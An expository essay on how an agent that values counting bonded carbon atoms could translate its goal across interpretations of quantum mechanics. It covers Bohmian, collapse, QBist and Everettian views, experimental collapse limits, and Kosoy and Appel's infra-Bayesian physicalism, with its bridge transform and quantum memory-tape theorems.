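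The exact agreement with ordinary quantum theory also depends on |ψ|² giving the right probabilities to begin with. In *The trouble with pilot-wave theory*, Valentini (2024) treats this as a state, like thermal equilibrium, that the early universe settled into but that some exotic particles may never have reached. For such particles, the Born rule could fail and signals could travel faster than light. Measurements of the cosmic microwave background neither support nor rule out the effect he expects. If he is right, a press controlled by one of these particles might make diamond with a probability other than 0.36.

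### Whether the empty packet contains carbon

If the particles are in the graphite packet, the diamond packet is empty, but it still exists and obeys the Schrödinger equation. David Deutsch concluded that pilot-wave theories are "parallel-universes theories in a state of chronic denial".

Brown and Wallace (2005), in *Solving the measurement problem*, support this charge by considering a measurement with a predictable result. If the electron is certain to be up, the wave function becomes a single packet in which the press has made diamond. They think this packet accounts for the diamond without any particles. If the electron is in a superposition instead, the same packet appears alongside a graphite packet. Putting particles in the graphite packet doesn't change the diamond packet, which should therefore still contain diamond.

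A Bohmian can reject the first step. Peter Holland says that a packet without particles has no definite pointer position or cat in it, even when the result is predictable. Brown and Wallace answer that a cat is a structure, and that we wouldn't call an object immaterial just because it was made of an unfamiliar field. The dispute is therefore about whether carbon is a structure or a particular kind of stuff. The carbon agent's old theory didn't distinguish the two, because everything with the structure of carbon was made of the same stuff.

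Other Bohmians treat the wave function as something like a law of nature, so objects could not be made of it. Brown and Wallace object that the wave function changes over time, could have been different, and has an enormously complex structure. Valentini agrees with them that the wave function is physical, and cites a 2012 theorem by Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph. *Can the ontology of Bohmian mechanics consists only in particles?* (2025) uses the same theorem to argue against an ontology of particles alone.

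Valentini gives a different defence, pointing out that packets in realistic systems soon spread over large regions, so an empty packet doesn't follow anything like a classical path. One can calculate the paths that particles would have taken in it, but one can also calculate the possible paths of a charged particle in an electric field without supposing that they are all real.

This reply works better for an agent that values definite histories than for the carbon agent. As with the sodium clusters that showed interference, the count *c* stays the same however widely the diamond's position spreads, so the structure the carbon agent cares about survives.

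A third defence is to stipulate what matters. *The Reality in Bohmian Quantum Mechanics* accepts that the formalism still contains many "empty wave" worlds, but postulates that our experience depends only on the particles' positions. That could settle the matter for an agent that cares about experiences. The carbon agent's goal isn't about experience, so it has to decide whether carbon patterns in empty packets count. If they do, it can value the whole state at ⟨*C*⟩, as an Everettian would; otherwise it values only *c*(*Q*).

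### Two objections to valuing Bohmian positions

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects that if Bohmian positions determine what an agent observes, its observations can't depend on momenta. She thinks even human observations probably depend on momenta, and that we can hardly assume otherwise for arbitrary agents. Bohmians can reply that people read results from the positions of pointers or ink, and Lazarovici argues that particle motions account for every empirical result. But an agent might store a memory in the direction of an electric current, and the particles could then have the same positions whichever memory it had. Kosoy's objection matters less for the carbon agent, because its goal is about positions.

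Kosoy's other objection is that the theory conflicts with relativity. In the theory, particles influence one another instantly across any distance, so it needs a preferred state of rest to define "instantly", although in equilibrium no experiment can detect it. Kosoy argues that the experiences of people moving close to the speed of light relative to this state of rest would then have no value.

The carbon agent has a similar problem. It counts nuclei with exactly four others within 2 ångströms, but relativity shortens moving objects along their direction of motion. In a diamond moving at more than about 61 percent of the speed of light, some of the next nearest nuclei, normally 2.52 ångströms away, would come within the cutoff, and the agent would stop counting atoms in an intact diamond. It could measure distances in the diamond's rest frame instead, but to find that frame it needs velocities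 as well as positions.

### Collapse with a mass density or with flashes

The best-known collapse theory is GRW, named after GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber. Each particle undergoes a collapse at random about once every 10¹⁵ seconds, or 30 million years. The collapse concentrates the wave function to within about 10⁻⁷ metres of a random point, which is more likely to be where |ψ|² is large. A gram of carbon contains so many particles that it undergoes roughly 900 million collapses per second. Diamond is denser than graphite, so most atoms' positions differ by much more than 10⁻⁷ metres between the two packets, and a single collapse almost eliminates one packet.

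A small speck can stay in a superposition for much longer. A cluster of 7,000 carbon atoms would undergo a collapse only about once every 250 years, and if the cluster were a few nanometres wide, even that collapse would be too coarse to distinguish diamond from graphite. Until something larger recorded the difference, the agent would still need a rule for valuing an indefinite count.

Allori and colleagues argue that the theory must also specify what matter is. In one version, called GRWm, matter is a continuous density:

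$$m(x)=\sum_i m_i\int|\psi|^2\,\delta(x-x_i)\,dx_1\cdots dx_n$$

The mass density at each point is the sum of each particle's mass multiplied by the probability density of finding it there. In a gram of diamond on a bench, this density has a peak at each nucleus, so the agent can count the peaks. The empty packet survives only as a faint, distorted remnant, which is the source of the counting anomaly. But if a diamond cluster flew through an interferometer, its mass would spread over more than a hundred nanometres. The separate peaks would disappear, even though the wave function would still give the atoms definite distances from one another.

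In another version, GRWf, matter consists of flashes, which are points in space and time at the centres of the collapses. Space is empty at almost every moment. A carbon atom flashes about once every 1.8 million years, and the flash's position can be off by about 650 carbon–carbon bond lengths. No pattern of flashes shows an atom bonded to four others, so a literal translation gives every lump of carbon a utility of zero. The agent could instead value lumps by the shape and density of their clouds of flashes, or count atoms in the wave function, although matter in GRWf isn't made of the wave function.

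The flash and mass-density versions always make the same predictions because they share the same collapses. Wherever the flashes show ink on a page, the mass density shows it too. The agent therefore can't use the predictions to determine whether the gram in front of it contains 5 × 10²² bonded atoms or none.

The mass density can also be combined with many worlds. Allori, Goldstein and colleagues (2009), in *Many-Worlds and Schrödinger's First Quantum Theory*, keep the formula for *m* but remove the collapses. The diamond and the graphite then occupy the same space without affecting each other:

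$$m(x)=0.36\,m_{\text{diamond}}(x)+0.64\,m_{\text{graphite}}(x)$$

They compare this to a badly tuned television that shows several channels at once. *Electron Charge Density* (2021) notes that each channel gets dimmer as worlds split, because each world contains less matter. In this theory the press really makes 0.36 grams of diamond. An agent that values mass would therefore have a reason to use branch weights even without the Deutsch–Wallace theorem. An agent that counts atoms would still find 5 × 10²² of them in the diamond. Ordinary Everettians predict the same observations, and Wallace thinks they can explain the familiar world without a mass density.

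### Experimental limits on collapse

Collapse theories differ from the Everett interpretation and from Bohmian mechanics in ways experiments can detect. Collapses destroy interference, slowly heat matter, and jostle charged particles, which should make the particles emit radiation.

The strictest limits come from searches for that radiation. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) used a xenon detector built to look for dark matter. It tested continuous spontaneous localisation, or CSL, in which collapse is gradual. Writing λ for the collapse rate and *r* for the distance to which collapse localises things, the result at 90 percent confidence was

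$$\lambda/r^2<3.0\times10^{-3}\ \text{s}^{-1}\,\text{m}^{-2}$$

With *r* at the usual 10⁻⁷ metres, λ must be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ per second, about a thirtieth of the GRW rate given above. The experiment also tested the Diósi–Penrose model, which links collapse to gravity and smears each particle's mass over a certain length. That length must be more than 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

*A High-Contrast Bragg Atom Interferometer for Testing Continuous Spontaneous Localization* (2026) looked for lost interference instead and set an upper limit of 1.27 × 10⁻⁵ per second on λ for *r* between 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁴ metres. At *r* = 10⁻⁶ metres, the xenon limit is about four billion times stricter. However, radiation searches depend on the process behind collapse fluctuating at high frequencies, so the xenon limit might not apply to a version without those fluctuations. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb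 Mediated Squeezing* (2026) proposes testing such versions with two cooled, charged nanospheres. If the spheres became entangled quickly enough, λ would have to be below 1.7 × 10⁻¹² per second.

Further work could also help distinguish collapse models from one another. Radiation from an atom's electrons and nucleus can partly cancel. *Atomic correlation effects in collapse-induced spontaneous radiation* (2026) calculates the emission from germanium and xenon with this effect included. CSL and the Diósi–Penrose model predict different cancellation at low energies.

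These limits still allow collapse in objects the size of the agent's diamonds. If λ were just below the xenon limit, a gram of carbon would undergo a collapse in well under a microsecond.

### When the quantum state is not a thing in the world

According to QBism, a quantum state represents one agent's degrees of belief about its own future experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum-Bayesian and Pragmatist Views of Quantum Theory* explains that QBists believe in an external world with rocks and trees, but deny that quantum theory describes it. On this view, carbon is part of the world, and quantum theory gives the agent no new ontology to translate its goal into.

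The agent can keep its old utility function but has trouble using it. QBism gives the agent a probability of 0.36 for the experience of seeing diamond, but no probability for a gram that it will never see or hear about, such as one made after someone has dismantled the agent. An agent that relied only on quantum theory would therefore plan for its own experiences, much like AIXI. To plan for unseen carbon, it would need beliefs about the world from some other source.

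The philosopher Richard Healey also denies that quantum states describe physical systems, but he treats the Born rule as objective advice about physical quantities. The advice applies when decoherence has given a claim about such a quantity a clear enough meaning, whether or not anyone looks. The agent can therefore assign a probability of 0.36 to unseen diamond. But if an isolated speck is in a superposition of diamond and graphite, a claim about how many bonded atoms it contains may have no clear meaning, in which case the old utility would be undefined.

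### One lottery, three agents

Suppose an agent can either take one gram of diamond for certain or enter a lottery that measures an electron and makes three grams with weight ½ and none with weight ½. The table shows how much three agents value the lottery: an Everettian who weights branches by the Born rule, a Bohmian who counts only particles, and a collapse theorist. Each agent values the certain gram at 1.

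| What the agent values | Everettian | Bohmian | Collapse theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grams on its own bench | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Square root of the grams on its own bench | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Square root of the grams in all of reality | 1.22 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

If utility depends on one world at a time, the three agents make the same choices. The Everettian averages over branches, the Bohmian over unknown particle positions, and the collapse theorist over random collapses, but all three use the same weights. They enter the lottery if they value every gram equally, and they take the certain gram if their utility is the square root of the amount.

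They disagree when utility depends on all worlds together. For the Everettian, the lottery is certain to make a weighted total of 1.5 grams, which is worth √1.5, or about 1.22. The other two expect either three grams or nothing in a single world, which is worth ½√3, or about 0.87. The certain gram is worth 1, so the Everettian enters the lottery and the others take the gram. A Bohmian who also counted patterns in empty packets would enter the lottery too.

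An agent that isn't sure which theory is true has to combine these values. Let *q* be its degree of belief in the Everett interpretation, and suppose it divides the rest between collapse and Bohmian mechanics with only particles counted. If it cares about the square root of the total in all of reality, it should enter the lottery when

$$1.22\,q+0.87\,(1-q)>1$$

which requires *q* to be above about 0.37. Experiments can change how much it believes in collapse. They can't help it choose between Everett and Bohm if |ψ|² gives the right probabilities, so it would have to rely on considerations such as simplicity.

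This calculation also assumes that a gram certain to be diamond is worth the same under every theory. If the agent decided that everything mattered ten times as much in an Everettian world, it would enter the lottery whenever *q* was above about 0.06. One reason against such a multiplier is that a translation must agree with the old utility wherever the old picture works, and a gram certain to be diamond was worth 1 before the agent knew about any of these theories. This requirement is harder to apply to GRWf, where the flashes contain no countable atoms.

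The agent must also decide whether empty packets count, which its beliefs about physics can't settle. Suppose it gives the Everett interpretation a probability of 0.2, Bohmian mechanics 0.3 and collapse 0.5. If empty packets don't count, the lottery is better only under Everett, which has a probability of 0.2, so the agent takes the certain gram. If they do count, the lottery is worth 1.22 under both Everett and Bohm, which have a combined probability of 0.5, so the agent enters the lottery.

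## Defining values over computations instead of matter

The carbon agent needed a separate translation of its goal for each version of quantum theory, and in one version it found no atoms to count. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, 2021) proposes a single ontology that should work under any physics, in which values apply to the computations the universe runs rather than to physical states. A program is the same mathematical object whatever the universe is made of, so a goal about programs keeps its meaning when the physics changes. Kosoy later renamed the theory formal computational realism.

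The proposal is meant to address a weakness in averaging over branches by weight. The expected loss, which is the negative of expected utility, depends on the ontology the agent uses to describe each world and on how it divides the quantum state into worlds. For the press, the usual division gave an expected utility of 0.36*N*, where *N* is the utility of a gram of diamond, but dividing the state into sums and differences of diamond and graphite gave 0.5*N*.

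Kosoy and Appel reject the alternative of fixing one ontology for an agent's values and requiring every physical hypothesis to include a map into it. Their agents, like AIXI, give more credence to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Once a hypothesis contains a map from quantum fields to paperclips, it takes few extra words to add that a constant of nature doubles if all the paperclips are red, so the agent would have to take this absurd exception seriously. Without the map, the same exception would need a very long description in terms of fields, and the agent could safely ignore it.

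### Beliefs without exact probabilities

Suppose the carbon agent knows only that a machine makes a gram of diamond with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Imprecise probability represents this belief by the whole range, without treating any value in the range as more likely than another. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each action by the worst case in the range, so it values the machine at 0.3*N*.

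nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes the theory as an approach to learning when the truth may lie outside all of the agent's hypotheses. An agent that is part of the universe is always in this position, since it cannot contain a complete description of something larger than itself.

In the formal version, a contribution θ on a finite set assigns each element a weight of zero or more, with a total of at most 1. A belief Θ is a closed, convex set of contributions that also includes every contribution smaller than one of its members. Its expected loss is

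$$\Theta(L)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_x\theta(x)L(x)$$

### Which computations the universe runs

In this theory, the universe contains a computation if some physical fact depends on its output. Suppose someone enters 7 × 9 into a working calculator. If the answer were different, the display would be different too, so the universe contains this computation. If nothing physical had ever depended on the answer, the universe would not contain the computation.

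The test requires the agent to treat programs' outputs as uncertain. Kosoy explains in the discussion of the 2021 article that with ordinary probabilities, nearly every program would count as always running. An agent already certain that 2 + 2 is 4 cannot ask what the world would be like if the answer were 5.

The bridge transform turns this idea into a calculation. Let Γ be the set of conceivable assignments of outputs to programs, most of them wrong, and let Φ be the set of possible physical states. The agent starts with a belief Θ about pairs (*y*, *x*), with *y* in Γ and *x* in Φ. The transform adds a set α of the assignments that the physical facts leave open. If all the assignments in α agree on a program's output, the universe runs that program.

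A contribution θ on triples (*y*, α, *x*) belongs to the transformed belief Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions. It must give weight only to triples in which *y* is in α, and for every function *s* from Γ to Γ it must satisfy

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{y\in\alpha}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta$$

Read from right to left, the expression replaces each *y* with *s*(*y*), deletes the triples in which the new assignment is not in α, and then drops α. The remainder must be something the agent already considered possible. So if physics does not determine an output, changing that output must not contradict the agent's beliefs about physics.

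For example, a lamp might respond unreliably to a single program that outputs 0 or 1. The lamp is green with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0, and otherwise it is red. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 on green and 0.1 on red. In this overlap, the lamp could look the same whatever the output was, so the highest probability that the universe is not running the program is 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for any single program with these two outputs, this maximum is one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions (half the sum of their absolute differences).

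The transform never sets an upper limit on which programs the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on another program.

### An agent with a memory tape

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which grew out of a question from Kosoy, applies the bridge transform to a simple quantum agent. The agent has a finite memory tape that starts blank. At each step, the agent makes an observation and uses its policy to choose an action based on its observations so far. The action is a unitary transformation of the environment, and the tape records both the observation and the action. The agent and its environment evolve together without collapse.

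The only programs in this model are the agent's own responses to possible observations. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its policy, which the article treats as representing free will. If the physical facts determine how the agent responds to a history, there is a copy of the agent that has seen that history.

The physical state consists of a result for every possible measurement on the agent and environment together. For a policy π and a measurement with projections $P_i$ after *t* steps, the Born rule gives the probability of result *i*:

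$$\Pr(i)=\|P_i\,V_\pi^{\,t}\,\psi_0\|^2$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the unitary transformation for one step and ψ₀ is the initial state. The model includes no assumptions about how the results of different measurements are correlated, because quantum theory gives no joint distribution for observables that do not commute. The Kochen–Specker theorem does not rule out such a state, since the same yes-or-no question may have different answers in different measurements.

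### Where the model departs from collapse

Let *p* be the probability of an event under the Copenhagen rule, which collapses the state after each observation. Let *q* be the highest probability, in the new model, that no copy of the agent observes the event. One might hope that *q* always equals 1 − *p*, but the article shows that this is false in general. If the agent has at least two possible actions, what holds (Theorem 4.19) is

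$$1-\sqrt{p(2-p)}\;\le\;q\;\le\;1-p$$

The upper bound comes from reading the tape at the end, which shows with probability *p* that a copy saw the event. The lower bound comes from comparing two policies that differ only in how the agent responds to the event. As with the lamp, the resulting states overlap. Their inner product is 1 − *p*, so the outcome distributions of any measurement on them differ by at most $\sqrt{p(2-p)}$ in total variation distance.

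| Copenhagen probability of the event | Lowest possible *q* | Highest possible *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

A counterexample to exact agreement needs only one observation and two actions. Suppose the agent sees diamond or graphite with equal amplitudes and then presses button 0 or button 1. Write $|D,0\rangle$ for the state in which it has seen diamond and pressed button 0, and so on. Its policy is to press 0 in either case. One possible measurement on the whole system asks whether it is in the state

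$$\frac{3|D,0\rangle-|D,1\rangle+|G,0\rangle+|G,1\rangle}{\sqrt{12}}$$

Under this policy, the answer is "yes" with probability 2/3. It would never be "yes" if the agent pressed button 1 on seeing diamond, whatever it did on seeing graphite. A "yes" therefore reveals how the agent responds to diamond, so a copy that sees diamond exists. The probability that no copy sees diamond is at most 1/3, whereas the Copenhagen rule gives 1/2. Other measurements reduce the 1/3 to about 0.13, which is the theorem's lower bound.

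By symmetry, the same limit applies to graphite, so both copies can exist together. The article uses another measurement to show that in this example they coexist with probability at least one half. This makes the model a kind of many-worlds theory, but Kosoy describes it as one in which only some branches exist.

The theorem still gives the agent a reason to trust its statistics. The record of at least 900 diamonds in 1,000 runs has a Copenhagen probability below 10⁻²⁷⁷, and the model guarantees a copy only with probability 1 − *q*, which is below 5 × 10⁻¹³⁹. Under the ordinary Everett interpretation, such a copy is certain to exist.

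The article also notes that a copy that has made a first observation can have a higher guaranteed probability than all its possible continuations combined. The article loosely describes this as Everett branches disappearing.

### Decisions in the long run

For an agent that cares only about its own observations, Kosoy and Appel define the loss by the best-off copy. If such an agent wants to see diamond, it values the press at (1 − *q*)*N*, which by the theorem lies between 0.36*N* and 0.77*N*. The value is 0.77*N* when the agent has exactly two possible actions after it looks, and it seems to approach 0.36*N* as the number of actions grows. The agent could therefore prefer the press to half a gram for certain, or the reverse, depending on how many actions it will have afterwards, though nothing in the old goal would explain such a preference.

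The two rules come closer together over many decisions. Suppose the agent incurs a loss at each of *T* steps and its observations identify the environment's state completely. The environment then behaves like a Markov decision process. This process is communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other with some probability above zero. In that case Theorem 4.26 says that, for every policy π,

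$$L_{\text{Cop}}(\pi^*)-o(T)\;\le\;L_{\text{IBP}}(\pi)\;\le\;L_{\text{Cop}}(\pi)$$

The subscripts distinguish the expected total loss under the Copenhagen rule from that under infra-Bayesian physicalism. π\* is the best policy under the Copenhagen rule, and *o*(*T*) becomes negligible compared with *T* as *T* grows. The best achievable losses per step therefore agree in the long run. A policy that is best under either rule is nearly best under the other.

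The theorem allows the two rules to disagree about some policies. If the first observation determines all later losses, the best-off copy keeps its advantage forever, and the totals can differ by an amount proportional to *T*. According to the article, its model is typically more optimistic than the Copenhagen rule in such cases, although the optimal policies still agree in the long run.

The model can also be used to choose policies where there is no decoherence. In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, a friend in a sealed laboratory measures a particle, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory in a way that can reveal interference. If the friend believed her measurement had collapsed the state, she would mispredict Wigner's result. The article assigns her a loss that depends only on this result, and finds that under infra-Bayesian physicalism she chooses the policy that is best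 if no collapse occurred.

### What the carbon agent would have to value

These theorems concern what copies of an agent observe. The memory-tape model has no program that represents diamond that nobody has seen, so it cannot yet express the carbon agent's goal. The article suggests that a realistic version would include many more programs, such as ones that calculate quantities in quantum field theory.

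Kosoy and Appel briefly discuss a diamond maximizer. They start with an agent that wants gliders, which are small moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A possible history of part of the grid counts as real if the universe runs the rule for every cell in it, including all earlier cells that could have affected them. The agent's loss depends on the best real history. For diamond, one would replace the Game of Life with a theory of physics that defines "diamond" and count a history as real if the universe runs a simulation of it.

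The agent still has to choose that theory. Kosoy and Appel say that it could define diamond in classical physics or by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics, and that neither choice is uniquely right. If the carbon agent chooses its old classical theory, the press's outcome is random under that theory, and the article leaves open how to handle random theories. If it chooses quantum mechanics, it must decide how much diamond a superposition contains, which was the original question. Kosoy objects that an agent with classical values could not tell which utility operator to adopt, but her proposal has much the same difficulty when the goal is about matter.

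The new goal can also be satisfied by simulating diamond. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains that whether a computation runs in a human brain or on a supercomputer matters to these agents only through its effects on other computations. A computer that simulated a gram of diamond in enough detail would therefore count, but the old utility function gives that computer no credit unless it contains real diamond. The proposal thus fails the test that a translation should agree with the old utility function where the old picture works, at least if the agent meant carbon as a material and not as a pattern of calculation.

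One commenter on the quantum article makes a similar point about information in general, writing that "drinking the wine is not reading the label". The comment is about consciousness, and a computationalist could reply that an experience is nothing more than the right computation. That reply is much less convincing for a gram of carbon. Kosoy and Appel think human preferences resemble the diamond maximizer's, because most of what people value involves other people, and a theory of people may be implicit in the brain. Their approach seems better suited to values about people than to values about carbon, provided a simulated person matters as much as any other.

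When a reader asked how the proposal identifies the right ontology, Kosoy answered that it does so by asserting that facts about computations are the right ontology, with separate methods for translating other goals into it. The quantum article also lists translation from more traditional loss functions as a limitation of the whole framework.

### Objections and a revision

A reader of the quantum article asked how probability distributions could represent interference. Kosoy replied that no theorem rules this out and that Bohmian mechanics already does something similar. Bell's theorem rules out only certain local theories, and she thinks it does not apply to a model with sets of probabilities and several coexisting worlds. She does not know whether her model is local.

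Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which computations the universe runs. If an agent's hypothesis includes a mathematical fact, the bridge transform treats the universe as containing that fact, so the result seems to depend on what the agent knows. They suggest as a possible answer that the agent's knowledge is itself part of the physical world, and that another agent who knew about it would have to agree with the first. They leave the formal work for later.

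The objection Kosoy considered strongest concerns the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never makes things worse. The principle follows because there is no upper limit on what the universe runs. An agent that disliked some computation would have to assume the worst case, in which the universe runs it whatever the agent does, so the agent would have no reason to prevent it. The principle makes the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome and implies that adding a separate world, however miserable, can never do harm.

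The carbon agent can accept this, because extra diamond never lowers its utility and a universe without diamond is already its worst case, but people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggest that humans may not be perfect physicalists, or that the formalism may be flawed. They also consider accepting the strange consequences.

The 2025 revision removes the principle. Its conservative bridge transform starts from the contributions in which the universe runs as little as the physics allows, and adds only what is needed to make them a valid belief. An agent can then believe, or prefer, that the universe does not run a certain computation. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar step in 2021, but they wanted added detail in a physical theory to only narrow an agent's beliefs about what the universe runs, and they expected that losing this property would make learning harder.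 Kosoy has said that the quantum results need rechecking for the non-monotonic version.
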